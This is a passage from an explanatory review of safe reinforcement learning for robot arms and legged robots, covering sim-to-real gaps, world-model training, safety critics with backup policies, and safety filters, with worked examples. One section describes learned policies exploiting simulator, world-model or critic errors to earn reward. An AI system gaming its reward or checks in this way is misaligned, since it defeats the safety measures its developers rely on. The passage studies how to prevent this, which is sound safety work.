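Sensor faults cause collisions too. *NavRL++* (2026) tested a policy trained without faults by adding realistic ones to a simulation in which a robot moves among obstacles. Perception failures had the largest effect, reducing the success rate by more than 5%. All the faults together reduced it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% where obstacles were dense. Training can include such faults, but only the ones developers anticipate.

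The quality of the simulated scene also matters. In *R2S-EGO* (2026), a G1 humanoid learned a task with a chair in two digital reconstructions of the scene. Policies from one reconstruction succeeded in 87% of simulated runs but 10% of real ones. With the better reconstruction, the figures were 98% and 83%. A high success rate in simulation therefore doesn't show that a policy is ready for hardware.

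Simulation can still help a team choose which policy to try first. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies both in simulation and on a low-cost arm. The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked all five in the right order.

### Collision rates in simulation and on hardware

Few studies measure the same policy's collisions both in simulation and on a physical robot. Kim, Seong and colleagues did so in *CostNav* (2025), using a robot that delivers popcorn along city pavements. They counted how often the robot tipped over in a collision or was hit so hard that a person had to recover it.

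| Measure | Simulation, 100 runs | Real robot, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time and undamaged | 70% | 63% |
| Person had to recover the robot | 20% | 25% |
| Average change in speed in a collision | 0.41 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Average impulse in a collision | 149 N·s | 67 N·s |
| Contacts with plants or fences, per run | Not recorded | 0.375 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the similar delivery rates that their simulation predicts real performance. The collision figures support this only weakly. A rate of 25% means two runs out of eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The simulated robot also ran into pedestrians, while the real failures involved plants and a fence, which the simulation results don't list. On the real robot, the average change in speed was three times as large as in simulation, but the average impulse was less than half as large.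 A simulator can apparently predict about the right number of failures but the wrong kinds, so a policy that learns to avoid the simulated failures may not avoid the real ones.

Fitting the simulator to the robot can make a large difference. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the four-legged Unitree Go2, whose built-in controller carries out speed commands. Their simulator's default motion model didn't match how this controller responds, so they recorded the real robot's movements and fitted two models to about 44 minutes of this data. One predicts how far the robot moves and turns after a command, and the other predicts the speed measurements the policy will receive.

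In 20 real runs among obstacles, the policy from the default simulator collided 16 times, while the policy from the fitted simulator never collided. The second policy's true collision rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Only that policy received its last five speed measurements, so these runs don't isolate the effect of fitting the simulator. In a different simulator with a wheeled robot, going back to the default motion model lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points, or by 16 when a planner supplied a rough route.

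### Learning inside a predicted video

A physics simulator needs a model of every object in the scene. A *world model* learns from recordings to predict what the camera will show after a given command, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. The policy can train in the predicted video.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this to collisions. It starts from a vision-language-action model that has already learned from collision-free demonstrations, and improves it in these steps:

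1. Given a camera image and an instruction, the policy proposes the next eight commands.
2. A small network, the *contact head*, estimates for each command the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle. Its inputs are the commands and a compressed form of the latest images.
3. The world model, a large video generator, predicts the eight images that would follow.
4. A success classifier scores each predicted image for whether the task is complete.
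5. The policy continues from the last predicted image, for up to 240 commands in short tasks and 512 in two-part tasks.
6. After 16 imagined runs from the same starting image, the program compares them and updates the policy.

Each run's reward r is the average of its success scores, and its cost c is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Using only the highest values keeps a brief collision from disappearing in the average. If a run of 240 steps has a contact probability of 0.9 for eight steps and zero for the rest, the average over all steps is 0.03, while the average of the top 16 is 0.45. The limit on the average cost is 0.2.

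The program then computes an overall score for each run:

score = (r − average r) / spread of r − η × (c − average c) / spread of c

Here the averages and spreads (standard deviations) come from the 16 runs, and η is the weight on safety. The update makes the commands in runs with positive scores more likely and those in runs with negative scores less likely. Suppose a run is one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost. With η = 0.2, its score is 0.6, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it, but with η = 0.6, its score is −0.2, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat it.

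After each group of runs, the program changes η by 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2), so η rises while the imagined runs are too dangerous. This is meant to avoid having to choose a fixed penalty, but the starting value still matters because training includes only 20 to 100 updates. On one simulated task, the arm succeeded without a collision in 38% of runs when η started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6.

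### SafeDojo on a real arm

The team tested the method on real Franka arms in five tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or bread in a toaster, with a box in the way each time. Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in total. The comparison included *WoVR* (2026), which also trains policies in a world model but has no separate safety cost.

| Method | Succeeded | Succeeded without touching the box |
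|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 20% | 10% |
| Training in a physics simulator with a safety limit | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

The arm touched the box in 22 of 33 successful runs with WoVR, but in only 3 of 38 with SafeDojo. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, although the two methods also differ in other ways. SafeDojo's total could be anywhere from 3 to 15 of 50 runs, because the results don't include how many of its 12 failed runs involved contact. It succeeded without contact in 35 of the 50 runs, and with this many trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

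The advantage was smaller in simulation, where the team ran many more tests. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 53% of runs and the best competing method in 45%. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the route, both did so in about 50%. A low predicted cost also did not ensure safety. On the task the team used to choose η, the final policy's average predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, but the arm still touched the obstacle in 28% of test runs.

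### When training exploits the model's mistakes

Every simulator and world model has errors, and optimisation can steer a policy towards the ones that raise its reward. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 imagined runs, the model wrongly shows the gripper passing through a corner of the box. This route is short, so it earns a high reward. If each update doubles the odds of taking it, then after ten updates the policy takes it in about half of all runs, and the share of runs the model gets wrong has risen from 0.1% to about 50%.

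Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites simulated robots that learned shortcuts through places where a real robot could not go. The simulator's rule for contact is one source of such behaviour. In the standard setting of a navigation benchmark, a robot that hits a wall slides along it. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) reports collisions in 39–57% of successful runs under this setting, depending on the policy. When the wall stopped the robot instead, the share of runs in which it got stuck rose from 4–6% to 43–71%.

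World models are also biased towards success, because most recordings of robots show tasks going well. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the world model predicted a video of a clean lift. A policy trained on such predictions is rewarded for commands that would fail on the real robot.

One remedy is an *uncertainty penalty*. The program trains several models on the same data and lowers the reward wherever their predictions differ, much as PL-MPC lowers its value estimates when its critics' estimates differ. Qian and colleagues tested such a method in simulation. It collided in about 26% of runs, compared with 27% for the default simulator's policy, which had no penalty. When a planner supplied a rough route, the method still collided in 26% of runs, while the default simulator's policy improved to 18%. The team had adapted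 the method to its own robot, so the original developers might have got better results. But the penalty also has a basic weakness, which is that models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If no recording contains a collision, all of them may predict a clear path through the box.

*HaWMPO* (2026) describes a variant that estimates how reliable each imagined run is and gives unreliable ones less weight. The variant improved results on a simulated benchmark, but its estimate relies on hand-picked warning signs, such as inconsistent depth in the images, which the developers note may miss some errors.

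Another remedy is to keep imagined runs short. A world model predicts each set of images from its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate. If each set of eight images has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the probability that a run stays accurate is 95% for 40 steps, 74% for 240 steps, and 53% for 512 steps. Short runs can still include the approach to the box if they start from many different points in real recordings. But they must last long enough to reach the collision, or the decision that made it unavoidable will look harmless. SafeDojo uses long runs and lists accumulating errors among its limits. It sometimes froze the input images during training to make the world model more tolerant of its own mistakes.

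Retraining the world model on fresh data addresses the cause more directly. As a policy improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes that the world model's training data don't contain. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) alternates between retraining the world model on runs of the updated policy and training the policy further. *WMPO* (2025) also fine-tunes its world model on the policy's own runs, partly to predict failures more accurately. Collecting these runs on hardware has the same drawback as DAgger, because an unfinished policy controls the robot.

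### Where does the data on contact come from?

If every recording shows the arm going around the box and lifting the cup, a world model can fit the data perfectly by ignoring the commands and predicting a lifted cup every time. More generally, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that when the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict that action's outcome correctly without learning what a different action would have done.

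SafeDojo gets its contact data from a physics simulator. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the contact head learned from 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without. The real-arm data consisted of 50 demonstrations per task, all free of collisions, so the contact head had no examples of a real collision. The real tests worked because a simulated touch looked enough like a real one. Those tests used a box, which is easy to simulate. A hanging cable or a glass door would be a harder test. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so the head cannot distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

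Teams can also stage failures on the real robot. Xu and colleagues replayed successful recordings but changed the commands partway through, so that the arm, for example, moved too far, tilted its wrist or let go too early. They varied the size of each change and kept both the failures and the runs that still succeeded. In two tests with a real arm and a cup, a world model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted something closer to success for 90% of the failing runs. It did so for 33% when its training included the staged runs.

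In simulation, the team also compared equal numbers of staged failures and ordinary failures by a policy. The gap between the predicted values of good and bad commands was 0.124 with the staged failures and 0.014 with the ordinary ones, probably because each staged failure is paired with a successful run that begins in the same way. However, on one set of tasks, the share of successful runs that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%, and on a set of longer tasks the model remained no better than chance at telling successful runs from failures.

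These were mostly failed grasps and placements, so the study doesn't show that the method would work for collisions with obstacles. A team could collect collision data in a similar way by having the arm slowly touch a padded box at a few chosen points. Planning the place and speed of every contact is much safer than waiting for an unfinished policy to cause collisions. But the data would cover only slow contact with padded boxes, and an arm moving ten times as fast has 100 times the kinetic energy.

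## Can a robot learn to foresee a collision and back away?

Recorded collisions can also train a *safety critic*, a network much smaller than a world model. It takes the robot's current state and a proposed action and estimates the risk of a later collision as a number between 0 and 1. When the estimate gets too high, a second controller, the *backup policy*, takes over and moves the robot away from danger. Otherwise, the policy that is learning the task is free to explore.

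### From a recorded collision to a warning

The ordinary critic in reinforcement learning predicts how much reward will follow an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used the same method to predict failures. Let c be 1 if the robot is in collision and 0 otherwise. The risk Q of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (expected Q at the next step)

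In a collision, the risk is 1 and the episode ends. In any other state, the risk is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ, so a collision counts for less the further in the future it is.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the arm is certain to hit the box if the current policy stays in control. One step before contact, the risk is 0.9. Two steps before, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and k steps before, it is 0.9^k. If the alarm threshold is 0.3, the alarm can sound up to 11 steps before the collision, because 0.9^11 is about 0.31 and 0.9^12 is about 0.28. At ten commands a second, that gives 1.1 seconds of warning. An arm moving at 1 m/s is then 1.1 m from the box, and the arm in the earlier example needs only 35 cm to stop.

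The warning comes later when the collision is uncertain. With a 50% chance of a collision and no other risk, the alarm sounds at most 4 steps ahead. A 30% chance of a collision at the very next step gives a risk of 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the alarm doesn't sound. The risk value combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would happen, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't limit the share of episodes that end in a collision to 30% or any other fixed figure.

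Nobody knows in advance when the arm will hit something, so the critic has to learn the risk from data. Like an ordinary critic, it corrects each estimate using its estimate for the next step, so the effect of a recorded collision spreads backwards one step at a time. If the data contains no collisions, the critic can satisfy the equation perfectly by predicting zero risk everywhere.

The estimated risk also depends on which policy produced the data. If an early, random policy steers the arm carefully for one step and then crashes it, the careful step looks dangerous too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions. The robot makes its mistakes in an earlier training phase where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator or at low speed. The critic then restricts the robot while it learns a new task.

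### Two policies for two purposes

Rejecting a dangerous action leaves open what the robot should do instead. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, assign that job to a separate backup policy, so that the *task policy* only has to maximise the reward. Their method works like this:

1. Record collisions on purpose. A person or a simple program starts the robot at random positions and steers it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't have to show the task.
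2. Train the critic on these recordings, and train the backup policy to choose actions to which the critic gives a low risk.
3. Begin learning the task. At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
4. If the risk is at or below the threshold, execute the proposed action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.
5. Store the result, update both policies and the critic, and go back to step 3.

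The backup policy can be a network that picks an action directly, or a planner that uses a learned dynamics model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted risk. In simulated tasks where an arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the planner worked much better than the network. The team suspects that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

Storing the task policy's proposed action in step 5 turned out to be essential. Suppose the task policy proposes moving the gripper 5 mm forward, towards the box, and the backup policy moves it 5 mm back instead. If the program stored "moved back, no progress", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and would keep repeating it. The program therefore stores "proposed forward, ended up further back, no progress" for the task policy, while the backup policy still learns from the action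 the robot executed. The danger zone then behaves like a springy wall to the task policy, which can learn to go around it.

However, a task policy that has learned to treat the box as a springy wall may not learn to avoid it. If bouncing off the wall moves the gripper in a useful direction, the task policy could even learn to push against it. Switching off the backup policy after training would then be dangerous.

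Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately in the block-lifting simulation. Without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded at the task. Skipping the pretraining on recorded collisions also made the results much worse. Freezing the critic and the backup policy after pretraining worsened them far less, so most of the useful knowledge about danger came from the deliberate collisions recorded for pretraining.

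The team normally used 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which showed a toppled block, but 1,000 steps were enough for good performance. If the proportion stayed the same, only about 18 of those 1,000 steps showed a toppled block. With fewer steps, performance fell clearly.

### A surgical robot among plastic obstacles

The team also trained a real robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which laboratories use to study robotic surgery. Its arms are delicate and expensive, and the cables that move them make control imprecise. The robot had to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. Its policies received only a 48-by-64-pixel image from an overhead camera. A separate network used joint readings to detect collisions.

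Before learning the task, the robot collected 6,000 steps of data by moving towards the nearest obstacle from random positions. It violated the constraint in 649 of these steps. The team then ran Recovery RL and two other methods three times each. One of the two did not account for safety. The other used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL but had a single policy, with a penalty for estimated risk whose weight was adjusted automatically.

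The score for each method was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

On this measure, Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method. In six simulated tasks, it did 2 to 20 times as well. It also did best in a second test on the real robot, which used an invisible forbidden zone instead of physical obstacles.

The score is a poor guide to how many collisions to expect. A robot with 2 successes and no violations scores 3, and so does a robot with 101 successes and 33 violations. The score also excludes the deliberate collisions in the recordings. A laboratory can make those gentle, but the owner of a surgical robot would still have to accept hundreds of steps in contact with obstacles before training begins. With only three runs per method, the factor of three is a rough estimate.

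### Noticing danger and getting out of it

A collision can happen because the critic failed to predict the danger or because the backup policy failed to escape it. To tell these cases apart, Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the backup policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

| Task | Backup network | Backup planner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated block lifting | 95% | 98% |
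| Simulated maze, position known | 83% | 86% |
| Simulated maze, camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Simulated block lifting near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Real surgical robot, camera images | 0% | Not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually detected the danger and activated the backup policy before the robot collided. Some of these detections may have come too late for any controller to help, because the arm was already in an inevitable collision state. The count includes late detections as failures of the backup policy.

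On the real robot, by contrast, the backup policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had rated the robot's last action as acceptable every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there. The share of undetected dangers was also higher for the moving arm in simulation and the camera-based maze than for the simpler tasks, which supports this conclusion.

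The two kinds of failure need different repairs. The share of dangerous situations that end well is

share resolved = share detected in time × share escaped once detected

If the critic detects 90% of dangers and the backup policy escapes 90% of those, the robot avoids 81% of collisions. If the critic detects only half of the dangers, even a perfect backup policy can't avoid more than 50%. A better escape manoeuvre would therefore not have helped the surgical robot. The block-lifting arm would have gained little from a better critic unless that critic gave earlier warnings.

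Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where escaping is the difficult part, the critic could call a human supervisor instead of the backup policy, but the supervisor would need enough warning. On the surgical robot, the discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05, so even a certain collision could exceed the threshold at most five steps ahead. At ten commands a second, that is half a second, about as long as a person needs to react. A higher discount factor would give more warning, but the team found that too high a value spreads the estimated risk over the whole space, until the critic can hardly distinguish safe places from dangerous ones.

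### When standing still is not safe

The simplest way for an arm on a fixed base to avoid a collision is to stop. Kiemel (2024) showed in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* that checking for a safe braking movement before each action strictly prevents collisions with stationary obstacles. But a person's hand or a falling object can still hit a stopped arm.

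*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a backup policy trained to avoid collisions. The policy learned in simulation, starting from random positions and speeds, and received a reward for keeping the arm at a distance from moving obstacles, stationary obstacles and its own links. Unlike in Recovery RL, training finishes before any task begins, so the same backup policy can protect the robot during many tasks.

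At each step, a physics simulator runs the task policy's proposed action, followed by a short period under the backup policy's control. If the simulated movement is collision-free, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's next action, which was part of the collision-free movement simulated one step earlier. As long as the simulation is accurate and looks far enough ahead, the robot always has an escape route that has been checked for collisions.

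The team used three simulated environments. In the first, two objects circled the arm on fixed paths. In the second, someone threw one ball after another at the arm from random directions. In the third, a person moved a hand to random points without paying attention to the robot. The task policy chose its actions at random. The table shows the average time until a collision.

| Environment | No backup policy | Braking | Learned backup, looking 2 s ahead |
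|---|---|---|---|
| Circling objects | 2.6 s | 14 s | Over 2,000 s |
| Thrown balls | 3.3 s | 21 s | 160 s |
| Person's hand | 3.4 s | 32 s | 72 s |

The learned backup policy also replaced fewer actions than braking did. Its success depended mostly on whether the obstacles were predictable. When the simulator was given the person's actual target, the time between collisions rose from 72 s to over 2,000 s. When the target was unknown, the program checked the escape route against a predicted hand movement that didn't happen.

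The thrown balls are also hard to avoid because the arm has no place to retreat to that they don't reach. In the other two environments, such a place exists, and the backup policy went more than 40,000 s without a collision when it was in permanent control. With the balls, it went 85 s on average before one hit the arm. A controller that always dodges the present ball can still end up badly placed for the next one.

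Looking two seconds ahead took the computer two to five times as long as the movement itself, which is too slow for a real robot. The team therefore trained *risk networks* to predict whether the backup policy would escape. The networks learned from simulated escape attempts, which a program labelled 1 if they ended in a collision and 0 if they didn't. With these networks, the whole calculation took less than a fifth of the available time, but their wrong predictions became a new source of collisions.

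A stricter risk threshold reduced collisions but slowed the robot down. When the robot learned to reach for targets among the thrown balls, the team set the threshold so that the backup policy replaced 15% of actions at the start of training. The trained robot reached 0.70 targets a second and had a collision every 69 s. Starting at 30% gave 0.52 targets a second and a collision every 89 s, which is still about 40 an hour. The collision rate also depended on the task. Near the person's hand, a robot that had learned to reach for targets collided every two or three minutes at best, while one that had learned to shoot balls into moving hoops went over 20,000 s without a collision.

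Kiemel and colleagues also ran a reaching policy on a real KUKA arm in the environment with the circling objects, assuming that the objects moved as they had in training. The test shows that the system can control a real arm fast enough, but not that it can track a real obstacle with a camera.

### Google's walking robot

The best evidence from real hardware concerns falls, the walking robot's equivalent of an arm's collisions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a 12.7 kg four-legged robot with two policies, as in Recovery RL, but replaced the learned critic with a list of warning signs. The recovery policy took over when the body was too low or too high, tilted too far, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. The team derived initial limits for these signs from the theory of how a robot can catch itself by stepping, then adjusted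 them on the real robot while a random policy controlled its walking.

For the recovery policy, the team compared a trained network with a model predictive controller tuned in simulation. The controller worked better on the real robot, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be overfitted to the simulator. Unlike the task policy in Recovery RL, the learning policy was directly trained to stay out of danger, because it received a penalty whenever it triggered a recovery.

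The robot learned three skills on hardware:

| Skill | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under recovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | Fell from 20% to almost 0 |
| Walking with its feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Fell from 82.5% to 67.5% |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact number of falls. After training, the first skill used 34% less energy than the robot's normal trot. The balancing result is a less impressive demonstration of safe learning because the recovery policy was in control most of the time and the learning policy had already trained in simulation.

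Yang and colleagues also tried Recovery RL on the narrow walk. In the first round of training on the real robot, both methods avoided falls, but Recovery RL's backup policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, so the learning policy could barely practise. In simulation, Recovery RL used its backup policy about four times as often as the new method and still fell more often (603 times compared with 335). A critic can evidently be too cautious in safe situations and still not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

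Yang and colleagues blame the way they pretrained the critic. They used a policy meant to make the robot fall as often as possible, so the critic learned little about what happens under a policy meant for walking. This comparison doesn't show how Recovery RL would have done with better recordings.

Rules like these suit a walking robot because its own sensors measure tilt and height directly. For the arm, "too close to the box" depends on where the box is and how fast the arm is approaching it. If engineers know both, they can write a rule or calculate a braking distance. A learned critic is more useful when the only information about the box comes from a camera image.

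### Overestimating risk on purpose

If a critic has to be wrong, too much caution is usually better than too little. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built this preference into the training. They add a term to the critic's usual prediction error, so that training minimises

prediction error + α × (average risk of recorded actions − average risk of the policy's actions)

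The program can reduce the second part by raising the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowering it for actions in the recordings. For an action that appears in both groups, the two changes mostly cancel. An action that the policy is likely to choose but the robot has rarely tried ends up with a higher estimated risk.

In a simplified case with one state and separate estimates for each action, the result is

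conservative estimate = ordinary estimate + α × (share of policy's choices / share of recordings − 1)

Suppose α is 0.5 and the arm can either advance slowly or swerve, each with an ordinary estimated risk of 0.1. Slow advances make up 90% of the recordings but 80% of the policy's current choices, so their estimated risk drops to 0.04. Swerves make up 10% of the recordings but 20% of the choices, so their estimated risk rises to 0.6. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the robot may advance but not swerve. The average estimate over the policy's choices rises from 0.1 to about 0.16.

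The same formula slightly underestimates the risk of familiar actions. A slow advance with an ordinary risk of 0.33 would get an estimate of 0.27 and pass the check when it should have failed.

There is no backup policy in this method. The program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose risk is below the threshold. If none passes, the robot executes the least risky of the 100. The threshold changes during training according to

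threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

With γ = 0.99, an allowed failure rate of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is only 0.0002. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can be that low, so the robot always has to fall back on the least risky candidate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block with an arm and walking on four legs. The rate of serious failures during training was up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and the robots learned the tasks about as well or better. The team also proved an upper limit on the probability of failure in every round of training.

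Failures still occurred when the allowed rate was zero. The critic's predictions were poor at the start of training, and the proof doesn't fully account for such errors. The proof also relies on every executed action passing the check, but when none of the 100 candidates passes, the robot executes the least risky one. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. With 500 steps per episode and ten commands a second, that would take a real robot almost seven hours, and most of the damage would happen in that time.

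More caution doesn't solve this, because if α is too large, almost no action passes, and without the rule about the 100 candidates the robot would stop. Labelled data worked better. In the car task, the team gave the critic 1,000 steps marked safe or unsafe before training, and failures dropped considerably. This agrees with the tests of Recovery RL, in which pretraining mattered more than later updates.

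### Where the critic has no data

A robot explores to reach unfamiliar situations, where the critic has the least data. Suppose the critic misses 1% of dangerous actions in familiar situations and 30% in unfamiliar ones. If one dangerous action in ten occurs in an unfamiliar situation, the overall miss rate is only 3.9%, but more than three quarters of the missed actions occur in unfamiliar situations.

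Searching for an action that the critic will approve increases the risk from the critic's errors. Suppose the arm is so close to the box that all 100 candidate actions are dangerous, and the critic has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one dangerous action is 63%. A task policy can also learn to exploit the critic's errors, just as it can exploit errors in a simulator.

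When the critic rates a dangerous passage as safe, the robot goes there and collides, and the new data correct the mistake. But when it rates a safe passage as dangerous, the robot stays away and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The error therefore persists, and may close off the only good route to the cup.

Recent research tries to treat a lack of data as a warning sign. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study safety estimates that a program learns inside a world model. They warn that these estimates can confidently rate an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe, and can even fail to prevent hazards that appeared in the training data. Their system therefore treats high uncertainty in the world model as a failure, like a collision.

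The system adds the uncertainty to the state and calculates, before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation, which actions would lead to too much uncertainty. It looks for actions that lead to a collision in the same way. It sets the limit on uncertainty using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calculates a threshold from errors on data held back from training. In simulation and on a real Franka arm with cameras, the system detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed actions that kept the robot in familiar situations.

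This depends on the world model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. The system measures uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks, so it can miss mistakes they all share. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the prediction errors the robot observes while it moves. After each step, the program compares the situation the world model predicted with the one inferred from the latest camera image. It uses recent errors to work out a range of situations the robot might be in, then uses the lowest safety estimate in that range. For example, if predictions of the arm's position have recently been off by 2 cm, the program would act as if the arm could be 2 cm closer to the box. This margin shrinks when the predictions improve.

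Observed prediction errors are harder to ignore than a network's own estimate of its uncertainty, but the robot can measure them only after it has moved. As a robot approaches a glass door, its world model could predict every image correctly until contact, so a safety margin based on those errors would stay small.

Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous also limits learning, because the robot has to enter unfamiliar places to improve. García and Fernández extended their helicopter's familiar region a little at a time, with a reliable older controller ready to take over. A learned backup policy is a weaker safeguard in unfamiliar places because it usually comes from the same data as the critic. If no recording shows the arm behind the box, the critic can't reliably estimate the danger there, and the backup policy hasn't been trained to move the arm out.

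## Can unsafe commands be blocked before they reach the motors?

A safety filter checks every command from the policy before it reaches the motors, passes safe ones on unchanged and changes or replaces the rest. If engineers know the shape of the arm, the position of the box and how quickly the motors can stop, the filter can calculate whether a command is safe. A learned safety critic needs recorded collisions, and its errors are largest where it has little data. The filter's calculation doesn't need recorded collisions, so it protects the robot starting with the policy's first random command.

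### Checking that the robot can still stop

A command can be harmless for the next tenth of a second and still make a collision unavoidable. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, therefore check every movement together with an emergency stop. Their policy chooses a new movement every 0.1 s, and the program then works through these steps:

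1. Compute the movement for the next 0.1 s.
2. Add a braking movement that brings every joint to a standstill as fast as its limits allow.
3. Simulate both and measure how close the robot comes to the obstacles and to itself.
4. If it always keeps a distance of at least 1 cm, execute the movement from step 1 and store the braking movement.
5. Otherwise, execute the next part of the braking movement stored earlier.

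Suppose the arm moves towards the box at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 25 cm to stop. When it is 40 cm from the box, moving at this speed for another 0.1 s would leave 30 cm, which is enough room to stop. At the next step, the same command would leave only 20 cm, so the program rejects it. The arm instead follows the stored braking movement and stops 5 cm from the box. Because that movement has already passed the check, a robot that starts from a safe standstill always has a safe way to continue.

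In simulation, Kiemel and Kröger had the two-armed humanoid ARMAR-6 make random movements for eight seconds at a time, as an untrained policy would. Without the filter, the robot collided in 75% of episodes, and a policy trained with a penalty for coming close to a collision still collided in 65%. With the filter, neither random nor trained policies caused any collisions in tests of 900 episodes.

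The 1 cm safety distance proved necessary. In tests with a four-armed version of the humanoid, the gap shrank to 2 mm at one point because the program checked distances only 100 times a second and the joints did not follow the planned movement exactly.

The method also relies on motors strong enough to carry out the planned stop. With its torque limits reduced by 40%, a simulated industrial arm exceeded them in 52% of episodes. An additional torque check in the simulation eliminated these violations but reduced the targets reached per episode from 8.9 to 8.2.

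Kiemel and Kröger then ran a policy trained in simulation on a real KUKA arm. They turned a monitor in front of the arm so that it blocked a target, and the arm braked before reaching it. This shows that the check is fast enough for one real arm, but they don't report how many runs they did. The program needs the position and shape of every obstacle, and the obstacles must not move.

### Replacing a command with the nearest allowed one

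Braking is a strong reaction to a command that is only slightly too fast. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, instead change the command as little as possible. If the policy proposes the joint movement a, their program looks for the movement x that solves

minimise (distance between x and a)², subject to Gx ≤ h

Each row of Gx ≤ h is one limit, for example on a joint's angle, speed or torque. Finding the allowed command nearest to the one the policy proposes is a *quadratic program*, and solving it added about 4 ms to each step. Suppose a limit allows the gripper to move at most 3 mm towards a box, and the policy proposes 5 mm towards it and 4 mm sideways. The nearest allowed movement is 3 mm towards the box and 4 mm sideways, so the arm can slide past the box instead of stopping in front of it.

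The obstacle limit applies once the arm comes within an *influence distance* of an obstacle:

approach speed ≤ ξ × (distance − safety distance) / (influence distance − safety distance)

The permitted speed falls from ξ at the influence distance to zero at the safety distance. If the arm is closer than that, it has to move away.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, using 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits. A camera tracked markers on the target and the obstacle. A policy trained in simulation without the filter reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon down, while a policy trained with the filter went around it. When someone moved an obstacle towards the arm, the arm backed away.

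In the most relevant test for learning on hardware, a real arm started with an untrained policy and learned to reach a fixed point near a cake. It never touched the cake in six hours. After each attempt, it retraced its path, because returning directly could have caused a collision. At 95% confidence, six hours without contact are compatible with a true rate as high as one collision every two hours. The task was also easy for a filter, since neither the target nor the cake moved.

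Kiemel and Kröger object that this kind of filter does not guarantee that an allowed command will exist at the next step. For example, if someone pushes the box towards the arm's elbow while the joint is already at the end of its range, the elbow cannot retreat as the obstacle limit requires without breaking the joint limit, so the quadratic program has no solution.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

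OptLayer's obstacle limit is a simple case of a *control barrier function*. An engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter then accepts only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room.

Suppose a gripper is 0.5 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.1 m away. Then h = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 m. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m/s, so if the policy commands 1.2 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.8 m/s. The limit falls in proportion to h as the gripper gets closer. If the gripper keeps moving at the limit, h halves about every 0.35 s, so the gripper approaches the 0.1 m margin but never crosses it. The filter doesn't change movements along the wall or away from it.

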